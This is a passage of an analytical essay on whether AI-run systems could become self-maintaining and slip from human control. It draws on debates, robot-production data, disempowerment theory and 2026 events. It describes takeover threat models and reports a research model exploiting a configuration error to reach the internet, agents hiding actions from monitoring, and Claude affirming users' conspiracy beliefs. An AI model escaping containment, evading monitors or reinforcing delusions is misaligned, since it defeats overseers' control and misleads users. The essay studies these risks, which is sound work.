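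AI staff are most likely to reduce momentum when the main obstacle is the staff's own work and habits, when one body can instruct all the agents, and when someone can check the result. They are more likely to increase it when the owners have lost the skill to judge the agents' work, depend on a supplier they cannot replace, or need consent from many others tied to the old course.

The same utility could become easier to redirect at first and harder later. In the first years after agents take over, its former engineers would still know what to ask for, and changing course might be easier than ever before. Twenty years later, the owners could give the same order just as easily, but they might have nobody who could tell whether the agents had carried it out.

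## What a system would still need from people

Owners who can't judge their agents' work might still count on other people to stop the utility, if it needs something they can refuse to supply. According to premise 4, it needs nothing of that kind. The agents in the invented utility plan the grid and pay the bills, but the utility still depends on other people for transformers, fuel, loans and its licence.

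| What the utility needs | Who supplies it now | Could they withhold it together? | What would end the dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical repair | Line crews and contractors | Yes, unless the agents can find other crews | Robots that repair the network and one another |
| Energy | Miners, gas workers, wind-farm technicians | Fuel, once stocks run out; nobody can withhold the wind | Automated mines, or wind and solar plant with automated upkeep |
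| Materials | Miners, smelters and hauliers in many countries | Rarely, except where one site dominates | Automated mining and transport |
| Chips | A few companies and their engineers | New chips, yes; installed ones keep working | Automated chip factories with automated suppliers |
| Capital | Banks, shareholders and savers | New money, yes | Profits large enough to pay for everything |
| Paying customers | Households and businesses | Hardly, because they need the power | Sales to other automated companies |
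| Permits | Legislators, regulators, courts and police | Yes, with one decision | No machine could supply them |

The power people have over a system depends less on how many of them supply an input than on whether they can cut it off. Many people mine, smelt and ship the metals in a power grid, but a utility that loses one copper mine can buy from another, and miners on different continents have no practical way to strike together. Advanced chips come from so few companies that one company's board or one government could cut off the supply.

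Lenders could stop the utility from expanding. Closing it would be harder, because an established company can pay for repairs out of its customers' bills, at least until a large loan falls due. Customers have little leverage, since a household that boycotts the utility has no electricity unless it has its own solar panels.

### The debate between Cotra and Lee

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators who examined OpenAI's July incident, has tried to forecast when machines could supply all the physical needs listed in the table. In January 2026 Cotra defined a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power stations, factories and robots they need, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. This is a severe version of the withdrawal test, because everyone withdraws at once and permanently, and the system has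 to grow as well as survive.

To meet the definition, AI systems must be able to do all this work, and somebody must also have put them in charge of it and built the robots. Cotra expects this to happen within a couple of years of the systems becoming capable of the work, because AI companies and chip makers would race to automate their own operations.

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient population of AIs might exist within five years and probably will within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, puts the chance at less than 10 per cent within 20 years. In their conversation, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he gives a median of 50 years and a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

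Much of the gap comes from a disagreement about robots. Cotra suspects that today's humanoid robots are useless mainly because of their software. If so, better AI could make the existing machines useful fairly quickly. Lee doubts that any current robot hand can match a human hand, which has many touch sensors and can pick up something fragile without crushing it. He is even more concerned about repairs. A human body works for decades and heals its own cuts, but a robot whose elbow motor fails every week is not worth buying.

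Lee's caution comes from experience. Six years before the conversation, he watched Starship's delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots still haven't spread everywhere. He blames some combination of engineering, maintenance work and thin profits. Even after somebody builds a humanoid robot as capable as a person, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to get to 100 million that are cheap and easy to repair.

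Lee and Cotra also disagree about tacit skill, knowledge people have but never write down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan each know which settings keep a particular machine running. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on much of that knowledge, since automating those jobs is profitable, and that more capable AI could work out the rest by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and learning from its mistakes.

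Lee's best argument is about the supply chain. If a factory needs a mineral from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do the 1 per cent of the work that the machines can't. Jobs like this are scattered across the world, in crawl spaces and up telephone poles, so a few thousand people could not cover them. Cotra replies that general-purpose robots will take over such jobs together, much as language models learned coding and essay writing from the same broad training. She also thinks superintelligent AI might skip humanoid robots and invent microscopic machines that copy themselves, though this is the hardest part of her forecast to check.

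Neither Lee nor Cotra bases their numbers on a model. Lee reasons from self-driving cars, which took years to go from handling 99 per cent of cases to nearly all of them, while Cotra reasons from language models, which improved at many things at once. Both would watch how fast manufacturers make humanoid robots, how good the robots' hands are, and how much the robots cost to buy and repair.

### Humanoid robots in 2026

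Production of humanoid robots is rising fast. An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng* (2026) cites a market researcher's estimate that manufacturers shipped 19,100 in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier. Chinese companies made more than 97 per cent of the 2026 total.

Counts of humanoid robots for 2025 vary widely. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) recorded about 7,000 sales worldwide, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026), while Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) gives 14,400 for Chinese manufacturers alone. The federation leaves out consumer robots, which may explain some of the difference. IFR's *Press Releases* (2026) report that factories installed far more conventional industrial robots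 that year, more than 600,000, which brought the number in use to 5 million.

Many of the humanoids do no productive work. The federation's secretary general said that many of those sold in 2025 had gone to research institutes and to companies collecting data to train AI, and that carmakers were testing them in numbers from one to dozens. Lambert (2026), citing The Information, reports in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* that Tesla's production of its Optimus robot reached several hundred a week in August 2026. Tesla keeps most of them for testing and training. Those in its factories work in supervised areas on jobs that engineers have programmed in advance.

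Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told investors in October that outside customers would have to wait until about the end of 2027 for the Optimus robot. Each one has roughly 10,000 parts, and Musk has said that output depends on the weakest link in the supply chain (易, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*). The hands remain the hardest part to build.

City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* (2026) describes 15 humanoid robots that have loaded more than 60,000 parts in a year at a Chinese wheel-bearing factory, with a success rate above 98 per cent. Each load takes a robot 35 to 40 seconds, a skilled worker about 15 and a fixed robotic arm as little as 10. The robots ran for about 1,000 hours in the year, presumably in total, because 60,000 loads at that speed take only about 600 hours. Each robot would therefore have done less than two weeks of full-time work. At a 98 per cent success rate,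 a robot working steadily would fail about twice an hour, and somebody would have to deal with the dropped part. According to the article, humanoids will need at least eight more years before they can do wiring, welding or painting in car production.

Other results favour Cotra. Kommersant's *IFR* (2026) reports that the battery maker CATL has replaced all manual work on one operation, fitting connectors, with a robot that is more than 99 per cent accurate. The American company Figure AI says its machines sorted parcels for about 200 hours without an operator. This is the company's own claim about a single repetitive job, but 200 hours is longer than the week Lee's imagined robot lasts before breaking down.

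Research robots still struggle with variety. *ChunkTrust* (2026), a study of how far ahead a robot should commit to its movements, tested a two-armed robot on four household tasks, including folding towels and moving bread to a plate. It reports an average score of 57.5 per cent even with the improved method and credit for partly finished tasks. In *Foresight* (2026), a study of failure detection, one robot completed a precise task with toy bricks in only 8 per cent of attempts, though another control program arranged objects successfully in 65 per cent. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) concludes that the most capable programs of this type cover a small fraction of the necessary behaviours and are far less reliable than people.

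So the number of robots is growing faster than their usefulness. Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would suggest he was wrong, because factories could adapt their machines to clumsy robot hands. Shipments have risen that quickly, nearly quadrupling in a year, though from a very low base. But none of these trials involved repairing a power line in a storm, and for now the utility's repair crews still have a veto.

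### Whether production needs human consumers

Robots that replaced the repair crews would earn no wages and buy no electricity. If machines took most people's jobs, the utility might have too few customers who could pay their bills. *The Silicon Leash*, by the blogger dnhkng, argues that mass unemployment would cut spending, that chip makers would then lose the sales that pay for factories costing $20 billion to $40 billion each, and that advanced AI would run out of hardware.

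Physically, though, production can continue without anyone to consume the product. Imagine a power company that sells only to a turbine factory, which sells only to the power company. A turbine generates 1,000 units of electricity before it wears out, and building a new one takes 400. The two companies can replace every turbine and still have 600 units left, enough to build one and a half more. They can live off each other as long as

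(electricity from one turbine) / (electricity needed to build one) > 1,

and here the ratio is 2.5. Real companies need thousands of other inputs, but the principle is the same for a longer loop, in which every round of production has to yield at least as much of each input as it uses up. Critch's production web is a loop of this sort.

AI agents could do the buying and selling. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes how agents with different skills might together do what none could do alone. In its example, an agent that needs a financial report gets a second agent to find the company's filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse the trend, and then writes the summary itself. In a market, the first agent could pay for these services and choose a cheap specialist over an expensive general model. Agents might also hire people for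 narrow jobs, such as manual work, while setting the objectives themselves. An AI-run utility could buy a fault diagnosis from another company's agent and pay a local electrician to climb the pole.

To safeguard future networks, Tomašev and colleagues propose that designers separate agent markets from real financial systems and critical infrastructure, and that people verify an agent's transactions before they take effect. An AI-run utility could not operate inside such a barrier, so its owners would have to do without that protection or approve its purchases themselves.

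These purchases are intermediate demand, which is what companies buy to make other things. Economists distinguish it from final demand, which includes household consumption and companies' investment in new plant. Investment can replace consumption for as long as somebody wants more plant. The owners of the power company in the example could spend the surplus 600 units on more turbines forever. If they instead took the surplus as dividends and heated their houses, the company would still replace its turbines but would stop adding more.

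The owners therefore make the decision, and ordinary consumers may have no part in it. A few very rich owners, or a government, could also buy enough to replace the spending of millions of poorer customers. These possibilities weaken dnhkng's argument about where an automated economy would end up. The argument is more plausible as a warning about the transition, because wages could fall within a few years, long before companies had rearranged their factories to supply one another.

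Ownership also matters because an agent can pay only from an account that belongs to some person, company or public body, and whoever controls the account can stop the payment. A company with no human members, of the sort Bayern describes, would have no owner who could stop its payments, but it would still need a bank to honour them.

### The AI industry as a test case

The AI industry comes closer to such a loop than electricity supply does, because AI systems help build their successors. Agents already write much of the code at AI companies and carry out well-defined research for them. Cotra points out that AI systems could also make their code more efficient and so run more copies of themselves on the same chips, though she expects such improvements to run out eventually.

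Chips wear out as well. AI Impacts, a research group, estimates that the processors that run AI last about five to seven years. If a sixth of the working processors failed each year and nobody supplied new ones, the agents would have to make their code 20 per cent more efficient every year to keep the same number of copies running, since 5/6 × 1.2 = 1. A boycott by chip makers would stop the industry from growing almost at once but might take years to shrink it.

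Making the replacements requires a long chain of suppliers. Globaia's map of the AI supply chain has 109 stages, from raw materials to finished services. At 32 of them, a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors use. Better AI can help design a memory chip, but it would still need people until it could also run the factory that makes the chip and the factories that equip it.

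The need for electricity is more immediate, since a data centre without power stops once its batteries and generators run out. A planned data centre in Queensland, with Anthropic as its main tenant, will need new generating capacity equal to a quarter of the state's power, according to Information Age's *Meta's robots threaten data centre jobs* (2026). The grid's staff could therefore stop the system sooner than the chip makers could, unless the site had its own power station.

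The same article shows that the industry needs more people to build data centres than to run them. Meta expects its $50 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana to create 7,500 jobs during construction but only 1,000 permanent ones. Meta is also testing robots that plug in network cables and press the power buttons on servers. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* (2026) reports one worker's fear that the robots could take over 80 per cent of the work. Existing data centres would keep running if the builders refused to work, and if the permanent staff at a site like Hyperion refused, the company would need to replace only a thousand people, or fewer once the robots worked well.

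Investors have power over the industry because it needs their money to grow before that growth earns anything. With a single site costing $50 billion, a loss of confidence could quickly halt construction. It would not switch off data centres already paid for, and a lender that seized one would have good reason to keep it running. Robotics is even more exposed. City News Service reports that investment in companies making complete humanoid robots has fallen noticeably in 2026, and ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026) notes that Tesla's quarterly profit fell by 43 per cent as it spent more on robots, computing and self-driving.

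Under the withdrawal test, the AI industry would fail within hours or days if grid operators withdrew, and within some years if only chip makers did. Cotra guesses that sustaining the current AI population takes tens of millions of people. She would like somebody to map the whole chain, work out how many of those people could disappear without affecting the AI, and track that number over time.

### When people are necessary but cannot refuse

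Complete self-sufficiency is a stricter condition than premise 4 requires. A system could depend on millions of people and still be safe from all of them if no group among them could practically withhold what it needs. Whether a group can do so depends on three lengths of time: how long the system can last on its stocks (*s*), how long the group can afford to refuse (*e*), and how long the system would take to replace the group (*r*). A refusal stops the system only if the group is still refusing, and still has no replacement, when the stocks run out:

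min(*e*, *r*) > *s*.

Say that the utility holds 60 days of coal and would need 90 days to find another supplier. If the miners can go without pay for 40 days, their strike fails, although the utility can't run without coal. With a strike fund that lasts 70 days, they win. (These numbers are invented too.)

AI agents could shift this inequality against the miners without automating the mine. They might see the strike coming and stockpile more coal, which raises *s*, or keep contracts ready with ten other suppliers, which lowers *r*. They might also make skilled workers easier to replace, so that a striking electrician would face competition from people with no electrical training. Cotra and Lee discuss people who wear cameras and earpieces while an AI tells them what to do. In an interview with Rodriguez, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo similarly suggests that superintelligent systems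 could coach unskilled workers through building jobs by phone.

Lee believes such an arrangement would be technically possible a decade or more before robots could do everything. He thinks it would require tens of millions of people and doubts they would put up with it. But a large total does not protect people if each group is small and easy to replace. Cotra is more worried about low totals. She says that once an AI population needs only thousands or hundreds of people, a few who were coerced or willing to defect could be enough to sustain a takeover.

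The weaker condition could therefore be met well before Cotra's milestone, and it may be enough for independence from human control. If the utility's agents ignore an order to close, and the staff, suppliers and lenders can't force them to comply by refusing to cooperate, the utility stays open against all their wishes. Cotra similarly thinks an AI takeover could succeed while the AI still relied on people for important physical work.

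### What states can still do

The obvious reply is that a government can send the police instead of withholding anything. A data centre the size of Hyperion covers nine square kilometres, so nobody can hide it, and engineers can disconnect it from the grid, under armed guard if necessary. Legal authority reaches further than physical force. A company owns its power stations only because courts recognise its title, and a court can freeze the company's accounts or hand the company to an administrator. The agents' contracts would also be worth much less if no court enforced them.

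States already use such powers on the machines an automated economy would need. An ninh Thủ đô reports that in late July 2026 the US government banned imports of some Chinese humanoid and four-legged robots and their parts, citing national security. Nearly all humanoids come from China, so the ban removed much of the supply to American buyers, whatever they were willing to pay.

This refutes premise 4 at present, for both the utility and the AI industry. It is less reassuring about the future, because governments may be unwilling to use their powers. A government that closes its data centres may lose tax revenue and fall behind a rival that keeps them open. Kokotajlo expects whoever first builds a robot economy run by superintelligent AI to gain enormous economic and military advantages. A company with sites and suppliers in fifteen countries can also survive a ban in one of them, unless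 that country controls a stage of production that nobody else can replace.

Using force also does more harm as people come to depend on a system. A government could disconnect a data centre in an afternoon if only office workers relied on it. But if hospitals, banks and the grid's control room ran on the same machines, disconnecting them might do more harm than the problem that prompted it, and ministers with the legal right to order it might sensibly decide not to.

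## How self-maintaining systems relate to gradual disempowerment

Ministers who keep a data centre running because hospitals rely on it are still acting for the public. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would keep acting for the public if they no longer needed it. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people, and that AI could end this dependence even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

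### Why institutions serve people

People influence large institutions deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and also by being needed. Someone in a rich country can buy a coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas want wages, and because she earns a wage herself. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, and about 60 per cent of its output goes to labour. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that being needed gives people more influence than their deliberate efforts do. This influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that didn't need people.

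If firms replace their workers with AI, people have less to spend, so producers have less reason to make what people want. Something similar could happen in culture. Ideas have always needed human followers, and an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas to one another could keep such an ideology going.

States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and have often given them schooling and political rights in return. Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens, are the closest existing example of states that need their citizens less. Their citizens take less part in politics, and their rulers can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might be in the same position. But Norway has remained a democracy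 despite selling a great deal of oil, probably because it was one long before it found the oil. Established institutions can evidently survive without one kind of dependence on the public. Norway still needs its officials and soldiers, though, so its example isn't evidence of what would happen if a state didn't need them either.

People may lose influence over a healthy institution when they use it to repair a failing one. If wages collapse, for example, the government could tax AI companies to pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden, because the state must now also make sure the economy serves people. Companies can also spend their profits on changing laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. Losing influence over the economy therefore makes it harder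 for people to keep their influence over the state and culture.

In the milder outcome, people grow richer but have less and less say. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until they can't afford necessities, and humanity might die out. History and economics support the individual steps. But nobody has estimated how strongly a loss in one area causes a loss in another, so the claim that the losses would compound is plausible but not established.

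### What momentum adds to the argument

Hughes explained why systems resist change, while Kulveit and colleagues explain why they might stop serving people, and a system can do either without the other. The American utilities of the 1920s resisted change strongly, yet they sold ever cheaper power to customers who wanted it, because they couldn't grow without customers. If a company's AI agents obeyed one selfish owner, he could redirect it in an afternoon, but it would do nothing for anyone else.

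In Hughes's utilities, the people who kept the system on course also tied it to the town's needs. An engineer with a career to protect had a reason to keep the system going as it was, but the company also had to pay her and sell power at a price her neighbours could afford. If agents replace her, the system loses some of its momentum, and the company is under less pressure to serve the town.

Momentum also helps to explain why people might not reverse the loss after noticing it. Kulveit and colleagues explain this mainly by competition, since a firm or country that restores human oversight may fall behind those that don't. Competition explains why nobody wants to move first, but it explains less well why a country would struggle to change course after its voters had agreed to. By then, lenders and suppliers would have vested interests in the AI-run plants, and few people would know how to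 run anything else.

A profession could start losing skills before AI is good enough to replace it. If students and employers expect AI to take over the profession, they stop paying for training in it, and the profession shrinks.

People may supply some of the new momentum too. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) imagines a political bloc of "AI loyalists", made up of entrepreneurs, employees of AI companies, infrastructure providers and service firms whose income depends on AI's continued expansion. They would have vested interests in Hughes's sense. These people would defend an AI-run system, so it could resist change for years even if its agents didn't care whether it survived.

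### A water supply and an oligarchy

Self-maintenance isn't sufficient for disempowerment. Suppose AI agents plan a town's water network, robots mend the pipes and build new pumps, and solar panels power everything. This system passes the withdrawal test, because the taps would still run if everyone who had ever worked there left. But it disempowers nobody, since the residents get clean, cheap water and their council can vote to change how the system operates.

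However, this example relies heavily on the council. The water system no longer needs the residents, but it serves them because the council can give it orders that officials, courts and police would enforce. Suppose the courts and police also ran without people. Each system might be as harmless on its own as the water supply, but the residents could not enforce a vote that all these systems disregarded. A society made up of self-maintaining systems may therefore be unsafe, even if any one of them would be safe in a society that otherwise needs people.

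Now suppose ten families in a country own the AI companies, and the agents obey the families perfectly. The agents run the farms, the factories and the police. A few thousand well-paid technicians repair the robots, and the systems would fail within a year if they left. Everyone else has enough to live on but no influence. Most people have lost their power even though the systems fail the withdrawal test, so self-maintenance is not necessary for disempowerment either. The systems are also not self-directing or independent of human control, since the families set their goals and could change them tomorrow.

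Self-maintenance matters more for how bad such a regime could become and how long it could last. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the most abhorrent regimes in history relied on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic human needs. The ten families have to look after their technicians and the people who train and supply them. If robots repaired one another, the families could neglect everyone but themselves, and if the agents also stopped obeying, the agents could neglect the families too.

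### Power over people and power to do things

Whether the oligarchy counts as human disempowerment depends on whose power we mean. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes power over people, which is the ability to get someone to do what she otherwise wouldn't, from power to do things, which is the ability to take a wide range of actions. Illegitimate power over others always comes at their expense, but power to do things need not. For example, a researcher who discovers a cure for cancer may get rich while her patients gain years of life.

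Bales describes three ways people can be powerless. Domination means someone has illegitimate power over them. Incapacitation means they can no longer build flourishing lives. Disenfranchisement means humanity has lost its influence over the course of civilisation. A dictator's whims would still count as human influence, so a society can be extremely unjust without humanity being disenfranchised. Bales writes about AI systems that seize power and sets aside gradual loss of power, but his terms are useful for both.

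| Case | Domination | Incapacitation | Disenfranchisement of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-maintaining water supply, under the council's control | No | No | No |
| The same water supply, if nobody could overrule it | Arguably | Not while the taps run | No, since it is only one system |
| Ten families with obedient AI | Yes, by the families | Depends on what the families allow | No, since ten families decide |
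| AI-run firms that trade mainly with one another and answer to nobody | Not necessarily | Yes, if they take the land and energy people need | Yes, if they make up most of the economy |

The hardest case is a water supply that nobody can overrule. According to the philosopher Philip Pettit, one party can dominate another merely by being able to interfere at will, whether or not it ever does. An uncontrollable water supply could cut off any street in town, so on Pettit's view the residents have already lost something, even if the water never stops. The water supply is therefore harmless because the council controls it, and self-maintenance matters because it removes one way of regaining that control.

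Bales also argues that AI systems would have reason to seek power over people only within a middle range of ability, where they could overpower people but would still need human labour or be vulnerable to human interference. If he is right, the danger changes as systems become better at maintaining themselves. While a utility's agents still need human repair crews, the agents might have a reason to coerce those crews. Once robots do the repairs, that reason disappears, but the agents could still take land and energy that people need.

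Even within the middle range, coercion might not be worthwhile, because trade is often a way to get labour with less effort and risk. Bales thinks the most extreme outcomes are likely only if AI systems pursue vast goals over long periods, but gradual disempowerment doesn't need such goals. Bales likens many systems, each taking a little, to a plague of locusts. The firms in Critch's production web could strip an economy in the same way, even if each pursued a modest target.

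### Feedback in the other direction

The people in these scenarios put up very little resistance. Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks this makes the scenarios implausible. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, as when AI replaces workers, workers lose influence, and AI replaces more of them. He says they leave out feedback that could slow the process, as when people who lose their jobs get angry, organise and force a change.

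Workers have resisted new technology many times. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. The workers AI threatens are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising than the machine-breakers were.

Jedlička also expects countries to take different paths. The European Union's tradition of employment protection and social security may soften the shock of lost jobs, and the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies deploy AI. He therefore doubts Kulveit and colleagues' warning that disempowerment would be "global and permanent".

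People might even react before the technology arrives. If enough customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Jedlička suggests that the expectation of extremely capable AI could likewise change society abruptly enough to redirect or prevent the AI's development. He calls this a "social singularity", by analogy with the technological singularity, a threshold beyond which AI would transform everything.

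His criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether institutions could correct one another, and they propose remedies such as taxing AI-generated revenue and restricting AI's ownership of assets. But they say little about open conflict, beyond suggesting that a state with advanced AI might predict and suppress unrest.

Jedlička also concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that a government may strengthen the existing order for decades by suppressing an uprising. He accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before a revolt interrupted them, and a revolt that came late enough might fail.

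### Whether people would still have leverage

People need more than anger to change a system. The striking screenwriters had leverage because studios needed scripts. A tax revolt can succeed if the government needs the money, and a crowd can win if the soldiers refuse to fire on it. All of this leverage comes from people being needed, so automation could take away their means of resisting while giving them more reason to resist. (The ability to judge AI's decisions may go as well, as Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues, though only with a simple simulation to support it.)

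Votes and lawsuits are different, because people can use them without having a job. A simple invented model helps to show how much depends on them. Let *A* be the share of all work that AI has taken over, and assume that discontent grows in proportion to it. Let *v* be the share of people's leverage that doesn't depend on their work, such as votes and access to courts. The rest shrinks as AI takes over. The pressure that people can put on the system is their discontent multiplied by their remaining leverage:

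*P* = *A* × [*v* + (1 − *v*)(1 − *A*)].

| Share of work done by AI (*A*) | Pressure if all leverage comes from work (*v* = 0) | Pressure if half of it does (*v* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.50 |

If people's leverage comes entirely from their work, resistance is strongest when AI does half of the work, and then it fades. If at least half of their leverage comes from other sources, resistance never declines. So Jedlička and his opponents could both be right about the early years, when discontent and leverage are both substantial, and still disagree about the eventual outcome.

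Kulveit and colleagues would probably say that *v* falls too, since a government that doesn't need its citizens may respond less to their votes. That is possible, but people can act before it happens. A movement that won binding limits on automation while AI did half of the work might need less leverage later, as long as somebody still enforced the limits.

### Texas pauses its data centres

In Texas, people have already resisted AI's expansion through politics, without withholding any labour. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre proposed for connection to the state's power grid and halted approvals until it was complete (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). The order covered more than 1,800 projects, which had requested 474 gigawatts of power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data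 center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn*.

Opposition had been growing all year among Democrats and Republicans, who worried about the grid, water supplies and pollution from new gas-fired generators. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that on 21 September Abbott told the state's environmental commission to stop issuing permits to data centres as well. In October, campaigners noticed that some construction permits were still going through. The commission suspended them, shut down its automated filing system and made companies apply on paper so its staff could review each application.

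Tom's Hardware reports that 17 permits were suspended and confirms that the automated system had still been approving them. An official who had read the governor's letter would presumably have stopped. The software kept approving permits because nobody had changed its instructions, which is what one would fear from a more automated state. But outsiders spotted the mistake within a few weeks, and the software did nothing to stop staff from turning it off.

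Abbott lost the election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until legislators passed new laws. Data centres were one issue among many, so the result doesn't show that they were why voters chose her. Later that month, Abbott's office told the commission that the grid operator had finished gathering information about effects on local communities, and the commission resumed permit reviews. The grid operator does not plan to report its full findings until 10 December. The commission deals only with air pollution and storm water, so its decision didn't by itself end the August pause on grid connections.

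Builders are hurrying to get their permits before Hinojosa takes office in January. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that SpaceX has already received an air pollution permit for a $24 billion data centre. If companies can start building by January, they will have lenders, contractors and perhaps local employees who want the work to continue. This ordinary human momentum will make a moratorium harder to impose on them than on companies still applying for permits.

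Some developers have also decided to build their own power plants, which would weaken the state's ability to stop them by refusing a grid connection. They would still need air pollution permits from the state, but a company can escape one form of state leverage this way without automating anybody's job.

New York has imposed a one-year ban on data centres larger than 50 megawatts. Amazon has dropped plans for four in Northern Virginia after a public outcry, and the land will go to housing. Public opposition is already changing where companies build, and Jedlička is right that a scenario without it is incomplete.

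The US government has not imposed a similar pause. Jedlička describes its approach as largely non-prescriptive, with voluntary risk management and a strategy that favours innovation. A company that Texas turns away can therefore look for a more welcoming state.

### OpenAI stops and restarts training

OpenAI itself decided to pause training of its most capable models in September, after one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after the company had tightened security and blocked internet access. OpenAI told the public about the resumption on 23 October, about three weeks later.

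The pause is a good example of feedback that slows a system. People noticed an error, stopped work and fixed the error. But they changed only the safeguards, and within weeks the company was again training more capable models. In Hughes's terms, the system briefly lost velocity but kept its direction.

AI agents also did some of the correcting. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the company fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. This probably improved the safeguards. It also means that the people who decided to restart training relied partly on agents to assess whether it was safe.

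They could not have paused anything without noticing what the model had done. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported that, in a pilot review earlier in the year, they had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

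These events can't settle the dispute about leverage, because everyone involved still needed people. Abbott needed votes, the commission needed staff to review the paper applications, and OpenAI needed people to run the company. The reply to Jedlička is about a time when this is no longer true. Still, it is encouraging for his side that opponents of data centres got their pause through politics and permits, which don't depend on what work people do.

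### What "Who's in Charge?" measured

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a more personal kind of disempowerment by analysing 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. The two lead researchers work at Anthropic, and two of their co-authors had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They define a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions don't match her values. Suppose she is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI model might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure her into putting the economy first although she cares more about the forest. It might also draft a public comment for her that misrepresents her views.

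A transcript seldom shows what a user values or does next, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, on a scale from none to severe. To protect users' privacy, they had one Claude model filter out irrelevant conversations and another rate the rest. More than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is reassuring but not a strict test, since the scale has only four levels.

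| What the study counted | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had acted on distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had taken actions at odds with their values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, in conversations about software development | Below 1% |

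In the worst cases, Claude told users they were right that others were conspiring against them, or wrote romantic messages that users seem to have sent word for word. Some later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The observed harm is probably an underestimate, because users who regret taking Claude's advice may never return to say so.

In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Users rated the conversations with this potential more favourably than average. The increase may partly reflect a change in who gives feedback, so it doesn't prove that newer models are more disempowering.

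None of this measures power over institutions. Sharma and colleagues say that even a prisoner can be empowered within her situation if she understands it and acts on her own values. By the same standard, a voter who knew how little her vote counted would not be disempowered, but a minister who let Claude write all his love letters might be, even if he still controlled a large budget.

The two kinds of disempowerment could be connected. Sharma and colleagues expect people who work with AI to outcompete people who work alone, before AI agents compete with either group. If these human-AI teams' work reflects human values less well, the economy could drift away from those values while people still hold the jobs. Distorted beliefs could also make it harder for citizens to organise. But a study of single conversations can't show whether either is happening.

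For institutions, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital. They would also record the number of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and how much money those systems spend without supervision. These figures would measure how much people had delegated, but not whether they could take it back.

Researchers would therefore also need to record what happens when someone tries to change a system's course. In Texas, for instance, they could count how many permits the filing system approved after the governor's letter of 21 September, and measure how long the staff took to stop the system.
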